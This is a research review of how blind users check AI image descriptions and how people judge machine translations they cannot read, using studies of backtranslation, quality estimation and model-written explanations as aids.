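How much this matters depends on why models make mistakes. Suppose three models each misread 10% of medicine labels. If their mistakes are independent, all three will misread the same label only once in 1,000 labels, and even then they may give different wrong answers. But if half of each model's mistakes come from glare or blur that leads all three to the same wrong reading, all three will give the same wrong answer for 5% of labels. The tool would list those answers under "agreements," the part of the summary that one participant felt "pretty secure" about.

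The counts can also make agreement look broader than it is. In one of the tool's sample descriptions, a coffee table has a top of marble (56%), glass (33%) or wood (11%). These percentages come from nine descriptions, three from each of three models. GPT-4o described marble three times and Gemini twice, Claude described glass three times, and Gemini described wood once. Running a model again can reveal answers that vary by chance, but if a model consistently misinterprets a photograph, its mistake will be counted three times. Users could choose to hear the counts for each model instead. Five participants liked that option best, though one of them noted that it meant keeping track of more information.

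A detail that only one model mentions is hard to judge, because that model may have invented it or the others may have left it out. Only some models mentioned Romania when describing the map of Americans' European ancestry. One participant flagged the claim about Romania as unreliable, but it was correct. The map contained so many numbers that each description covered only some of them.

Omissions are hard to detect even when every statement in a description is true. In *Beyond Being Accurate*, Kim, Oskiper and colleagues (2026) asked ten blind and low-vision people to reproduce 3D models in clay. Sighted researchers played an AI assistant and answered questions from prepared scripts. Participants found the answers good enough for a general impression but consistently inadequate for specifying changes to the object, because they didn't know about features they hadn't thought to ask about.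 A second description can reveal an omission, but only if the user doesn't dismiss the extra detail as invented.

### Detail as a sign of reliability

When participants in the experiment by Chen and colleagues had only a single description, they couldn't compare it with others and relied on how it was written. Missing detail accounted for 13 of their 24 flags. One person objected that a description of a medicine left out the dose and ingredients, and another wondered why a description of a graph didn't mention its x-axis. Five more flags were prompted by tentative phrases such as "it appears to be," and four were based on experience of what models get wrong. One participant considered the description of a bar graph very reliable because it contained no "perhaps" or "there may be," although that graph was among the images with the most factual errors.

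Missing detail was of some use as a cue on these images. Only six of the 24 flags did not point to an incorrect or speculative claim, so at least seven of the 13 based on missing detail did. A model that can't read a blurred label may well describe it vaguely. But relying on this cue means trusting detailed answers more, and a model can supply detail that the photograph doesn't support.

*Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* tested six models and classified the information in each answer. All six added information from outside the image more often when the photograph didn't contain the answer. GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 55% of its answers to unanswerable questions and 45% of its answers to answerable ones. For LLaVA, an open model, the figures were 33% and 15%. Some of this was probably sensible advice on where else to look, and the human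 experts who answered the same questions showed a similar pattern. Still, a reader who takes extra information as a sign that the model saw the object clearly will sometimes be wrong.

GPT-4V often combined a guess with a warning. For the unanswerable questions, 64% of its replies contained an answer and 59% contained a statement that it couldn't answer, so at least 23% contained both. A typical reply of this kind says that a jar might hold pasta sauce, judging by its colors, and then adds that the text isn't fully legible, so a listener who stops after the first sentence hears only the guess.

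The same research compared how blind and sighted people rated long answers. Some raters had the image and others did not, with blind raters given a written description in place of the image. Blind raters tended to find incorrect answers more plausible than sighted raters did. Seeing the photograph doesn't seem to fully explain this difference, since sighted people's ratings were a poor guide to blind people's ratings even when the sighted raters didn't have the image. Sighted people may also know more about how things usually look, which would help them recognize unlikely combinations of details. The ratings don't measure how often blind users detect errors, but they suggest that sighted testers will underestimate how convincing an error is to people who depend on the description. Blind raters also considered extra details less relevant than sighted raters did, so they were not simply impressed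 by length.

### Asking a sighted person

Blind users can check a description independently by asking a sighted person to look at the object. Be My Eyes connects them with volunteers by video, and Aira connects them with trained agents for a fee. Of the 26 people interviewed by Alharbi and colleagues, 22 used Be My Eyes and 16 used Aira. Interviewees valued being able to ask a helper follow-up questions, such as whether a blue was dark or light. A helper can also tell the user to move the camera left or closer, whereas Seeing AI only announces which edge of a page is visible, so the user has to work out where to move.

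Much of this checking was informal. One interviewee asked the drivers who picked them up what color their shirt was. Another doubted Be My AI's description of a vending machine in a school staff room because they had never come across one in the other schools where they had worked. They asked some teachers, who confirmed that there was one. Without that answer, the interviewee would reasonably have rejected a correct description.

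Privacy limits how often people can do this, but it can also be a reason to avoid AI. In the foundation's survey, 60% of people who used AI descriptions would prefer AI to a human reader for sensitive material if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled users would choose AI if it shared the images with a technology company. One person interviewed by Alharbi and colleagues used both human help and AI to read a utility bill. Their father showed them where to point the camera so that the app could read the amount due without capturing the account number.

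When people ask for help also affects which errors they catch. Another interviewee asked a sighted person when something was important and the AI's answer seemed wrong. This saves effort and can correct errors the user already suspects, but it misses a wrong dose that sounds normal. Users would catch some of those errors if they decided in advance to check certain documents with another person, however the AI's answer sounds. The survey respondent who had used AI to read the tube of skin medicine resolved to confirm such instructions with a person every time.

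## Reading a translation without knowing the original language

Someone who reads a machine translation can understand it but can't check it against the ground truth, which is the meaning of the original. Many translation apps show the original beside the translation, but that is little help to someone who doesn't know the language.

### Fluency and adequacy

Translation researchers distinguish fluency, which is how well a translation reads in its own language, from adequacy, which is how much of the original's meaning it conveys. A reader who doesn't know the source language can judge fluency but not adequacy, because judging adequacy requires comparing the translation with the original.

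*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a museum experiment in which the Spanish sentence "Había varias pantallas chicas," meaning "There were several small screens," was translated as "There were several girls in glasses." The word *chica* can mean "small" or "girl." The English sentence is grammatical and describes an ordinary scene, so a reader who doesn't know Spanish has no reason to suspect an error.

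Fluency used to be a better clue to adequacy, meaning how well a translation conveys the original. In earlier evaluations, translations that scored badly on fluency or adequacy usually scored badly on both, so clumsy wording was a reasonable warning sign. Neural systems, which had taken over by the late 2010s, produce smoother text, but it sometimes has nothing to do with the original. In October 2017, Israeli police mistakenly arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them."

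In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) tested how the two kinds of error affect trust. They analyzed answers from 89 people in the United States who each read five translated news passages. After each passage, participants rated their trust in the system, then saw a human translation and could revise their rating. Everyone saw good translations of the first, second, third and fifth passages. For the fourth, 29 people saw another good translation, 32 saw a clumsy one, and 28 saw one that was fluent but wrong.

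The clumsy translation cut average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31, though trust recovered after the next good passage. The fluent but wrong translation lowered it by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the group that saw only good translations. Average trust in the wrong passage itself was 3.00 before participants read a human translation that contradicted it and 3.11 afterwards. Martindale and Carpuat didn't check whether people understood the human translation, so some may have missed the contradiction. They also used only one passage for each kind of error. Still, the result suggests even an independent check may not help much if people don't look for differences.

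### The museum experiment

Xiao and colleagues studied both how people rate a faulty translation and what they do with it. They asked visitors at Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C., to help a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum and find something she had lost. They analyzed the responses of 452 people who completed the task on their own.

Each visitor received four short messages in Spanish with English translations. For each message, they rated the translation as correct, unclear or problematic, chose which of two pictures showed the place described, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then learned whether they had chosen the right picture. The first and last translations were correct, and the middle two contained errors. The researchers randomly assigned each visitor to one of three kinds of error:

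- Fluency errors made the English clumsy without affecting the choice of picture. One translation mentioned "the children's bros in the library room" instead of children's books.
- Harmless adequacy errors changed the meaning but still led to the right picture.
- Misleading adequacy errors changed the meaning and led to the wrong picture.

The mistranslated sentence about girls in glasses appeared in both adequacy conditions, and whether the error did any harm depended on which pictures the reader had to choose between. In the harmless version, the right picture showed screens with women in glasses on them, so people could choose it by relying on the mistranslation. In the misleading version, the right picture showed framed screens on a wall and the wrong one showed a girl in glasses.

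| Knowledge of Spanish | Visitors | Errors rated worse than correct translations | Choice of picture after a misleading error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | None | Less accurate |
| Some | 353 | Fluency errors only | Less accurate |
| High | 36 | All three kinds | As accurate as with a correct translation |

People who knew a little Spanish could therefore notice clumsy translations but not wrong ones. A little Spanish may sometimes make an error more convincing. Another message, "Vi una historia cobrar vida," was about a story coming to life, but it was translated as "I saw history come to life." Someone who recognizes *historia* could easily take its resemblance to "history" as a sign that the translation is right.

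The result for people who knew no Spanish is surprising, because when the researchers tested their materials, native English speakers recognized the clumsy sentences from the English alone. But those testers were judging the English, while the museum visitors were judging whether the translation was correct. A visitor who couldn't read the Spanish may have assumed the original was odd too, much as some blind Twitter readers found explanations for captions that didn't fit.

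The study may also have included too few visitors without Spanish to detect a difference. Xiao and colleagues compared average ratings, so "none" in the table means that they found no statistically significant difference, and some individuals may well have been suspicious. The 63 visitors without Spanish were divided among three kinds of error, about 21 for each, and each person saw only two faulty translations. A modest ability to notice clumsy English could go undetected in a group that small. The highly proficient group was even smaller, with about 12 people for each kind of error, but its ratings differed for all three kinds, so its advantage must have been large.

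The main estimate from the researchers' statistical model implies that misleading errors divided the odds of choosing the right picture by about nine. Someone who would be right 90% of the time with a correct translation would be right only about half the time with a misleading one, although the size of the effect depended on how much Spanish people knew. People who knew more Spanish were more confident overall, but the kind of error made no significant difference to how confident people were, so confidence was not a useful sign that a translation was misleading.

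### Relying on a translation for lack of an alternative

Xiao and colleagues conclude that visitors who didn't know Spanish often relied on bad translations because they had no way to assess them, not because they believed them. These visitors were less confident in their choices than people who knew Spanish well, but they chose the picture that the translation suggested.

This differs from overtrust, in which a person believes a system is more reliable than it is. Suppose a reader correctly thinks that a translation will lead them to the right one of two pictures 70% of the time. Guessing without it would be right 50% of the time, so they should follow the translation even though they expect it to mislead them 30% of the time. Both this reader and an overtrusting one will act on wrong translations, which counts as overreliance. But a warning about errors can help only the overtrusting reader,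 because the first already knows the risk and needs either another source of information or a way to check the translation.

The museum study supports this explanation only indirectly. The researchers inferred it from people's confidence and reported strategies, and did not ask them why they had followed a particular translation. Participants also had to choose a picture and could not decline or ask for help. Some visitors may have believed what they read, and average confidence can't distinguish them from those who doubted the translation but had no better option.

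*Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation* (Deng, Mehandru and colleagues, 2022) offers more direct evidence from interviews with 20 clinicians in the United States, many of whom distrusted machine translation for medical conversations. One family physician used Google Translate "out of sheer desperation" with speakers of rarer languages, after waiting on hold for 15 minutes at six in the morning without reaching an interpreter. A surgeon used it only for Spanish, because they could tell whether the Spanish was right. When clinicians needed a patient's consent, they took the time to call an interpreter. Their reliance on the software depended on the stakes and on who else was available, as well as on how accurate they thought it was.

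### What people learn from a bad outcome

After the four messages, Xiao and colleagues asked visitors how willing they would be to use the translator again, on a five-point scale. The average was 3.00 for people who had seen harmless adequacy errors, 2.90 for those who had seen misleading ones and 2.81 for those who had seen clumsy English. The two differences from 3.00 were statistically significant but small, and no group saw only correct translations for comparison. Similarly, Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2026), in *OUVIA*, found that people sending translations they couldn't read rated the translations lower after learning how well the recipients had understood.

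People who had seen harmless adequacy errors learned that they had chosen the right picture, so the feedback gave them no reason to doubt the translation. Everyday life can mislead people in the same way when a mistranslation does no harm. A traveler who misunderstands a sign but still finds the right platform has no reason to think the app made a mistake.

Visitors who had chosen wrongly because of an error were also more likely to report comparing the Spanish with the English. This was sensible, but it did not make people without good Spanish accurate. People can learn from a bad outcome that checking matters and still lack the knowledge to do it. The stakes were very low, and Xiao and colleagues had designed the errors for the experiment, so people might react more strongly to a real mistake with real consequences.

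Longer practice doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) gave 45 people 16 short passages of spoken French with machine translations into English. For each passage, participants could spend points to have a professional retranslate particular sentences. A question-answering program then used the final English text to answer a question. Participants gained points if the answer was right and lost points if an error they had missed made it wrong. Eleven of the 16 passages contained an error that would cause a wrong answer.

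People with intermediate or fluent French improved as they went along. The 13 with only basic French did not learn where the translations were likely to fail and tended to request more retranslations to avoid the penalty. Incomplete or unnatural English was among the easiest signs of error to learn. Participants had the most trouble with errors linked to the topic of a passage, although the software did worse on sport than on science.

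The program answered 64% of the questions correctly for the group with basic French and 70% for the fluent group. If we assume that it always got the five unproblematic passages right, people with basic French fixed about 48% of the harmful errors and fluent speakers about 56%. These figures resemble detection rates, but they don't include false alarms. The final scores do reflect unnecessary requests, and they differed more, averaging 38.5 points for basic French and 57.0 for fluent French.

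Some participants saw suspected errors highlighted in the translation. The program answered 70% of their questions correctly, compared with 65% for people with no help, but their average score was lower (38.5 against 46.9) because they often requested a retranslation of whatever was highlighted. The highlighting software had access to a correct English version, which an ordinary reader would not have.

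### Misreading earthquake instructions

In *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging*, Ayvazyan, Hao and Pym (2026) used ChatGPT to translate earthquake safety advice from an Australian government website into Chinese and Spanish. They shortened the text so that passages that seemed faulty made up more of it. More than 60 Chinese-speaking and 55 Spanish-speaking translation students then read it without the English original and answered questions about what to do.

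| Original instruction | Readers | Right | Not sure | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not use a doorway | Spanish | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Do not use a doorway | Chinese | 66% | 0% | 34% |
| Proceed cautiously (in a car, after the shaking) | Spanish | 25% | 2% | 73% |
| Keep a simple list of what to do | Chinese | 46% | 0% | 54% |
| Hold on | Spanish | 79% | 8% | 12% |
| Take cover | Chinese | 94% | 0% | 6% |

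The doorway instruction means that people should not normally shelter under a door frame. The Spanish translation used *puerta*, which means "door", and many readers thought they should not open a door or walk through one. The Chinese translation of "drop to the ground" used a verb that can also mean lying face down, and about half of the Chinese readers' answers included that dangerous position.

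For every instruction in the table, more readers chose a wrong meaning than said they were unsure. Few seem to have noticed that they might be misunderstanding the advice, although the table doesn't measure detection directly, because someone can be sure of what a sentence means and still suspect that it is a bad translation. Ordinary readers might do worse than translation students, but they would encounter fewer errors in the full text. Ayvazyan and colleagues had no comparison group reading a professional translation, so some of the confusion may come from the terse English wording or from the questions.

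Readers could also recover from errors when the context made the meaning clear. The Chinese word for "cover" usually refers to covering fire in a battle, but 94% of readers understood that they should find something to shelter under, since the military meaning makes no sense in earthquake advice. Common sense helped less with the doorway, because someone could plausibly want to avoid opening doors during an earthquake.

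ChatGPT's translations improved during the research. By April 2025 it was translating "doorway" correctly into Spanish without special instructions, though the problem with "drop" remained. These particular errors therefore don't reliably show what current models get wrong.

### When readers can see and understand the original

Ayvazyan and colleagues later gave the students the English text, told them that ChatGPT had produced the translation, and asked them to correct it. Only 13% of the Spanish speakers changed the word for "door," which almost half of them had misunderstood. Some of the others may have understood the sentence correctly and considered it good enough. But the students knew both languages and had the original, so access to the source did not ensure that they would correct even a consequential error.

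Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, removed the language barrier. They told 306 participants, nearly all native English speakers, that software had translated an English passage into Chinese and back. Participants could compare the original with the final version. Some saw an easy-to-read AI paraphrase, and others saw the same paraphrase after a researcher had restored content it had lost.

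For simple stories, people rated the more faithful version 0.58 points higher on a seven-point scale. For difficult passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, the difference was only 0.02, even though the faithful version shared far more of its vocabulary with the original. Participants may have been unable to compare the difficult texts, or they may have thought easier reading made up for the missing content. We can't tell which from a single rating of overall quality. Either way, even people who can read the original may approve of a translation without checking that it preserves the meaning.

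### Live speech and public services

Listeners to live translation have even less to work with, because the words disappear as soon as they hear them. In *Understanding AI interpreting in context*, Matsushita (2026) had 56 current and former journalists in Japan listen to a climate press conference interpreted into Japanese. Half heard a professional interpreter and half heard an AI system. On a ten-question test of what the speaker had said, the average score was 4.5 with the human interpreter and 3.7 with the AI. The AI's listeners answered "Don't Know" 17.9% of the time. Matsushita measured comprehension and did not ask listeners to identify errors, so a low score could reflect a tiring voice as well as a wrong translation. *Bridging the Usability Gap* (2026) notes that current AI interpreters usually give the most probable translation without signaling doubt, whereas a human interpreter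 can ask the speaker to repeat something.

Public services already use machine translation, but there is little evidence on how many errors their staff catch. *AI Translation in UK Public Services*, a summary from the Chartered Institute of Linguists (CIOL), describes research in which a third of 2,500 frontline workers were using AI translation at work. Evidence from asylum cases consists mainly of individual mistakes, and only those that someone noticed. The Japan Times (2023), citing the founder of a group that translates asylum applications, reported that apps had turned applicants' names into months of the year and mixed up pronouns.

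*LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes an Ohio emergency call center's system for translating text messages to 911, which is advertised as supporting 55 languages. Dispatchers see both the original message and the translation, but they typically can't read the original. No human translator checks the messages, even afterwards, and the center has no ongoing evaluation of the system, so errors can go unmeasured. The person texting doesn't learn that software is translating the conversation.

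Two colleagues of the researchers tested the service in Arabic and Nepali, and both ran into problems. The service supported only formal Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages, and it recognized Nepali only in its traditional script, although most local Nepali speakers text in the Latin alphabet. A dispatcher who knew neither language would have struggled to discover these limitations.

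The center's dispatchers ask everyone who texts whether they can safely call instead, and human interpreters are available for voice calls. Dispatchers ask this even if nobody has noticed a mistranslation. But the service exists partly for people who are deaf or who would be in danger if someone heard them speak, and they may have to depend on the translation.

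## Sending a translation one cannot read

An Ohio dispatcher who texts a reply in a language they don't know has the opposite problem from someone reading a translation, because they know what the original says but can't read what the other person will receive. The same is true of a doctor who hands a patient translated instructions or a traveler who emails a hotel through a translation app.

Senders can't judge the translation themselves, but another AI can give them something they understand, such as a verdict on its quality or a translation back into their own language. This is the closest everyday counterpart to the assisted oversight that AI researchers propose, in which a person decides whether to accept one AI's work with help from a second AI that also makes mistakes.

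### How the aids work and fail

Backtranslation means translating a machine translation back into the original language so that the sender can compare the result with the original text. Many people do this by swapping the two languages in an ordinary translation app. If the result differs from the original, one of the two translations is wrong, but the sender can't tell which.

*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, by Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), includes a sentence telling a patient why they "were in the hospital." Translated into Chinese and back, the sentence became "You are in the hospital." Chinese verbs don't change form for tense, so the system translating back into English had to infer the tense, and the Chinese may have been correct.

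Translating a message back can also hide an error by correcting it. *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021) records a case in which a system translated "I teach my son English" into Czech with the word for an Englishman instead of the word for the language. A literal translation back into English would mention an Englishman and alert the sender. But translation systems favor likely wording, and "I teach my son English" is far more likely than "I teach my son Englishman." If the system picks the likelier sentence, the sender sees exactly what they wrote and has no sign that the Czech still contains the wrong word.

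These two faults limit even a sender who spots every difference between the original and the back-translation. Suppose the translation gets 100 of 1,000 sentences wrong. Translating it back hides 30 of those errors by repairing them and introduces a visible mistake into 90 of the 900 good sentences. The sender will find the other 70 errors but also suspect 90 good translations, so more than half of the sentences that look wrong will be fine.

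Quality estimation uses a model to predict how good a translation is without a human reference translation. Developers train the model on translations that people have scored or corrected, and it then scores new translations by comparing them with their source texts. Mehandru and colleagues used a model whose scores run from −1 to 1 and converted them into three messages. Above 0.101, the message said the meaning was consistent with the source. Between 0.072 and 0.101, it said the translation kept most of the meaning, and below 0.072, only some of it.

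The researchers set those limits using one bilingual physician's judgments of 125 sentences from simulated consultations, and limits that suit conversation may not suit written instructions. More fundamentally, the score measures general quality rather than danger, so a long sentence that is right except for the dose may score well. The sender also gets only a verdict, with nothing to compare against what they meant.

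Error highlighting applies the same idea to individual words. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, colored suspect words in a Spanish translation by how serious the error seemed. People who knew no Spanish couldn't read the colored words, and one participant complained that the highlights never explained what they meant. Omissions are even harder to show this way because the translation contains no word to color. Zouhar and colleagues highlighted words in the English original instead. The sender can rephrase those words, but another program has to match words between the two languages, and that program makes its own errors.

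In a model-written explanation, a language model reads both texts and describes how good the translation is. Ki and colleagues had Llama-3 70B, an open model from Meta, do this in fewer than three sentences. An explanation can name the exact problem in plain English, but the sender can't read the Spanish it describes and so can't tell a justified criticism from an invented one. AI-written critiques in oversight research carry the same risk.

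A question-and-answer table takes more steps. A model breaks the English original into simple facts, writes questions about them, and answers each question twice, once from the original and once from a backtranslation. The table shows the two answers side by side, in orange if they are the same or nearly so and in blue if they differ. For example, if the original says that some patients have very mild symptoms, one question might be what kind of symptoms they have. Answers of "very mild" and "severe" would show the sender that the meaning had changed and where.

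This table has the main fault of backtranslation, because an error that is corrected when the text is translated back will not appear in the second set of answers. It can also miss an error that none of the questions cover, and Ki and colleagues' tables averaged fewer than three questions per sentence. The color depends on wording, so "two weeks" and "14 days" would probably appear in blue.

### Physicians and discharge instructions

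Mehandru and colleagues tested backtranslation and quality estimation with 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. They took 28 sentences from six real discharge notes, the instructions emergency patients take home, and translated them into Chinese with Google Translate. They favored sentences that were complex or contained ambiguous words, so errors were more common than usual.

Three bilingual physicians judged 15 of the translations adequate and 13 inadequate. They also rated how much clinical harm each translation might do, from insignificant to life-threatening, and rated nine as at least moderately risky.

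Each physician went through all 28 sentences first without help and then with an aid. Thirty-five physicians, chosen at random, got backtranslation, and the other 30 got quality estimation. Both times, they decided whether they would give the translation to a patient who read only Chinese, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers told them to assume that an interpreter had already gone over the instructions with the patient.

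The main measure was confidence-weighted accuracy, which rewards people for being sure when they are right and penalizes them for being sure when they are wrong. A right decision means giving the patient an adequate translation or withholding an inadequate one. For *S* sentences, the score is

confidence-weighted accuracy = (1/*S*) × Σ (±*c*/5)

where *c* is the physician's confidence in a decision and the sign is plus if the decision was right and minus if it was wrong. A fully confident right answer therefore adds 1, a fully confident wrong answer subtracts 1, and a wrong answer with the lowest confidence subtracts only 0.2. A physician who was always right but never confident would score just 0.2. The published averages appear to be multiplied by 100.

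The average rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with quality estimation, a statistically significant improvement, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with backtranslation. Everyone saw the aided sentences second, so practice could have helped, but the backtranslation group had the same practice and barely improved.

The order reversed for dangerous translations. Mehandru and colleagues published the results for seven of the sentences:

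| What the instruction was about | Clinical risk | Right decisions with backtranslation | Right decisions with quality estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure diagnosis and three medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons having drained the knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Why the patient fainted | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
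| Not drinking or driving while taking Norco, a painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoiding ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

For the antibiotic doses, 94% of physicians given backtranslation withheld the faulty translation, compared with 53% of those given quality estimation. The original seizure instruction recommended a one-week "bridge" of clonazepam, meaning a short course to cover a gap. When a person translated the Chinese back into English, the result included a diagnosis of "seizure of seizure" and a medicine called "Clonazepam-am-bridge," errors a physician could notice without knowing Chinese.

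The estimator's messages help explain why physicians who relied on it missed so much. It labeled two of the nine risky translations consistent with the source. Another five, including both high-risk sentences, got the middle message, that they kept most of the meaning. A physician can't tell from that message whether the missing part is a polite phrase or a dose.

Physicians could have done better with the same messages by withholding every translation that the estimator did not rate as consistent. This rule would have caught seven of the nine risky translations and nine of the 13 inadequate ones, but it would also have withheld five of the 15 adequate ones. On the six risky sentences in the table, physicians caught 46% on average, whereas the rule would have caught at least four. Many physicians seem to have read "most of the meaning" as good enough.

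Most physicians in both groups appear to have accepted an inadequate translation of the warning to avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin. This assumes that the bilingual physicians had judged the translation inadequate, as its place among the faulty examples suggests. Translating it back may have removed the error, or physicians may have noticed a flaw and considered it harmless, since the rated risk was only mild. The results can't distinguish these explanations, but they show that backtranslation's advantage does not extend to every error.

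### Why the overall score and the dangerous errors disagree

Backtranslation could catch more dangerous errors without improving the overall score because the physicians who used it did worse on good translations. Confidence-weighted accuracy was higher with quality estimation for adequate translations and with backtranslation for inadequate ones. Awkward English in the backtranslations probably led physicians to withhold translations that patients would have understood.

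Backtranslation may therefore have made physicians warier as well as better informed. The table gives detection rates without the false alarm rates that should accompany them. It also omits how many physicians withheld each translation before they had any aid, so we can't tell how much of the 94% is due to backtranslation.

Confidence-weighted accuracy also counts every sentence equally. Withholding a good reminder to drink water lowers the score as much as passing on a garbled seizure prescription. In a hospital, the second mistake can do far more harm, and the two don't occur equally often. Mehandru and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 8% of Google Translate's Chinese translations of sentences from discharge instructions risked significant harm.

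Suppose 80 of 1,000 sentences are harmful and physicians detect them at the rates for the antibiotic instruction. The real figures for how often physicians reject good translations are missing, so suppose also that they reject 40% of them with backtranslation and 15% with quality estimation.

| Per 1,000 sentences | Backtranslation | Quality estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful translations given to patients | 5 | 38 |
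| Good translations withheld | 368 | 138 |

Backtranslation is clearly better if an interpreter can quickly write out the withheld sentences. Its advantage is less clear if the patient goes home with no written instructions, because patients forget what they hear and the withheld sentences may include most of what they needed.

Physicians who used the estimator felt more confident about using it in their work (2.6 out of 5) than the other group did about using Google Translate (1.6). Seeing the return translations may have made the Google Translate group realize how often the software goes wrong. If an aid leaves overseers dissatisfied because it shows them real errors, the aid is not necessarily at fault.

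### Four aids compared on Spanish health advice

Ki and colleagues studied an everyday version of the same decision. They asked English speakers with little or no Spanish to imagine sharing official COVID-19 guidance with a Spanish-speaking neighbor. For each of 20 translations, participants decided whether it was safe to share or needed a bilingual person to review it first. They then got one of four aids and decided again. The researchers recruited 73 people and analyzed responses from 72, with 18 for each aid.

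Bilingual raters judged ten of the translations safe to share and ten unsafe. Earlier work had created the faults by changing or removing part of the meaning of correct translations, or by making smaller alterations such as a misspelling. Five of the ten safe translations contained one of these smaller alterations.

| Aid | Accuracy before aid | Accuracy with aid | Bad translations caught with aid | Good translations rejected with aid | Accepted error rate with aid |
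|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 0.593 | 0.647 | 54.6% | 24.7% | 38% |
| Explanations | 0.634 | 0.693 | 68.1% | 29.1% | 31% |
| Backtranslation | 0.603 | 0.716 | 62.2% | 19.5% | 32% |
| Question-and-answer tables | 0.659 | 0.765 | 68.7% | 15.2% | 27% |

Without any aid, participants overall caught 50.9% of the bad translations and rejected 26.7% of the good ones, which is slightly better than chance. Some participants could read a few Spanish words, and a missing clause can make a translation look too short. Bad translations made up 40% of those they would have shared without help.

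Question-and-answer tables gave the best final accuracy, but the people who got them were already the most accurate before seeing them. Backtranslation improved accuracy by 0.113 and the tables by 0.106, and the two groups' final scores did not differ significantly. Explanations improved accuracy by 0.059. Error highlights improved it by 0.054, which was not statistically significant.

Even with the tables, participants missed nearly a third of the bad translations, and 27% of the translations they accepted were bad. That share is high partly because half of all the translations were bad. If one in ten had been bad and people had detected them equally well, the share would have been about 7% without an aid and 4% with the tables.

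Ki and colleagues used Llama-3 70B to write both the explanations and the tables, so the better results with the tables are unlikely to come from a more capable assistant. One likely reason is that the tables let people use their own understanding of the English. A person can see that "mild" and "severe" don't match, but has to trust an explanation of what the Spanish says. However, the tables also drew on Google Translate, so the two aids differed in their evidence as well as their format.

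### Why explanations seemed as helpful as better aids

Participants gave explanations, backtranslation and question-and-answer tables the same helpfulness rating, 4.39 out of 5. Records of how people changed their minds, covering 360 decisions for each aid, show why that rating is misleading.

| Aid | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong | Net improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 52 | 36 | 16 |
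| Explanations | 69 | 48 | 21 |
| Backtranslation | 68 | 26 | 42 |
| Question-and-answer tables | 68 | 28 | 40 |

With explanations, people corrected as many wrong decisions as they did with the two better aids. But they also abandoned 48 right decisions, nearly twice as many as with either of the other aids. Someone who reads an explanation and changes their mind believes they have corrected a mistake, whether or not they have. People changed their decisions 117 times with explanations, compared with 94 times with backtranslation and 96 with the tables. They had no reason to rate explanations lower unless they found out which changes were wrong, and the procedure did not include telling them.

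With explanations, participants also didn't have to judge the translations themselves. People may value that in itself, and it is a real convenience when the answer is right. One participant wrote of the aid, "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish."

In 31 of the 48 changes from right to wrong, people switched to rejecting a good translation, and in the other 17 they switched to accepting a bad one. Ki and colleagues count all 48 as over-reliance on the aid. Only the 17 show over-reliance on a wrong translation, while the 31 are false alarms. Explanations helped people catch more errors mainly by making them reject more translations, including good ones.

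Correct explanations could have caused some of these false alarms. If an explanation correctly identifies a misspelling or an unnatural word order, a person who can't read Spanish may not know that the flaw is harmless. Some participants commented that the explanations covered phrasing and style. The published results don't separate correct explanations from wrong ones, so we can't tell how often people were misled and how often they gave too much weight to something true.

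Backtranslation had the opposite effect on good translations. People newly accepted 31 of them and newly rejected only ten. Backtranslation tends to repair errors, which can hide serious mistakes, but it may have helped here by hiding trivial ones that would only worry the sender. For example, a misspelled Spanish word usually comes back as the right English word.

### An earlier experiment with confidence

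Before these experiments, Zouhar and colleagues had found that backtranslation made people more confident without significantly improving their translations. They gave 52 English speakers a series of web forms, each with a request already filled in, such as a special request to a hotel. Participants had to convey the request in Czech or Estonian by writing in English and checking the machine translation, rewording the English as often as they liked. The aids varied between forms and included backtranslation, highlighting and suggested paraphrases. Native speakers later rated the final translations.

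Backtranslation raised participants' confidence by 0.6 points on a five-point scale. Translation quality was slightly higher with backtranslation, but the difference was not significant.

Translations already averaged 4.19 out of 5, which left little room for improvement. Participants also revised less than they could have. In almost 69% of the completed forms, the researchers found no usable earlier draft to compare with the final text, so the aid often did not prompt better wording as intended.

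When people did revise with backtranslation alone, the translation matched their own English better, by 0.33 points, but their English moved 0.24 points further from the request they were supposed to convey. Someone who rewords a sentence until the backtranslation looks right may end up with a sentence that is easy to translate but no longer says quite what they meant. Rewording could also make the translation worse. One participant changed "has expired" to "out of date" in a question about an ID, and the Czech changed from a correct translation to a phrase meaning that the ID had become obsolete.

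Participants' confidence depended much more on which aid they had than on how good their translation was. It averaged 4.15 when backtranslation was the only aid and 2.84 when highlighting was, but the quality ratings were similar, at 4.24 and 4.13. Across all the forms, the correlation between confidence and overall quality was only 0.14. The extra confidence may still have been justified, since most of the translations were good and people who can't read a correct translation may well be too cautious.

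### Reconciling the three experiments

The results of the three experiments on backtranslation look contradictory. Backtranslation raised confidence but not quality in the first, caught dangerous errors without improving the overall score in the second, and improved nearly everything in the third.

Part of the explanation is that participants had different options when they found an error. Physicians could withhold a faulty translation and the imagined neighbors could ask for a review, so they only had to notice a problem. Zouhar and colleagues' participants had to fix it, and the return translation shows that a sentence is wrong but not how to correct it. Errors were also much more common in the two later experiments, where about half of the translations were faulty, so an aid for detecting errors had far more opportunity to help.

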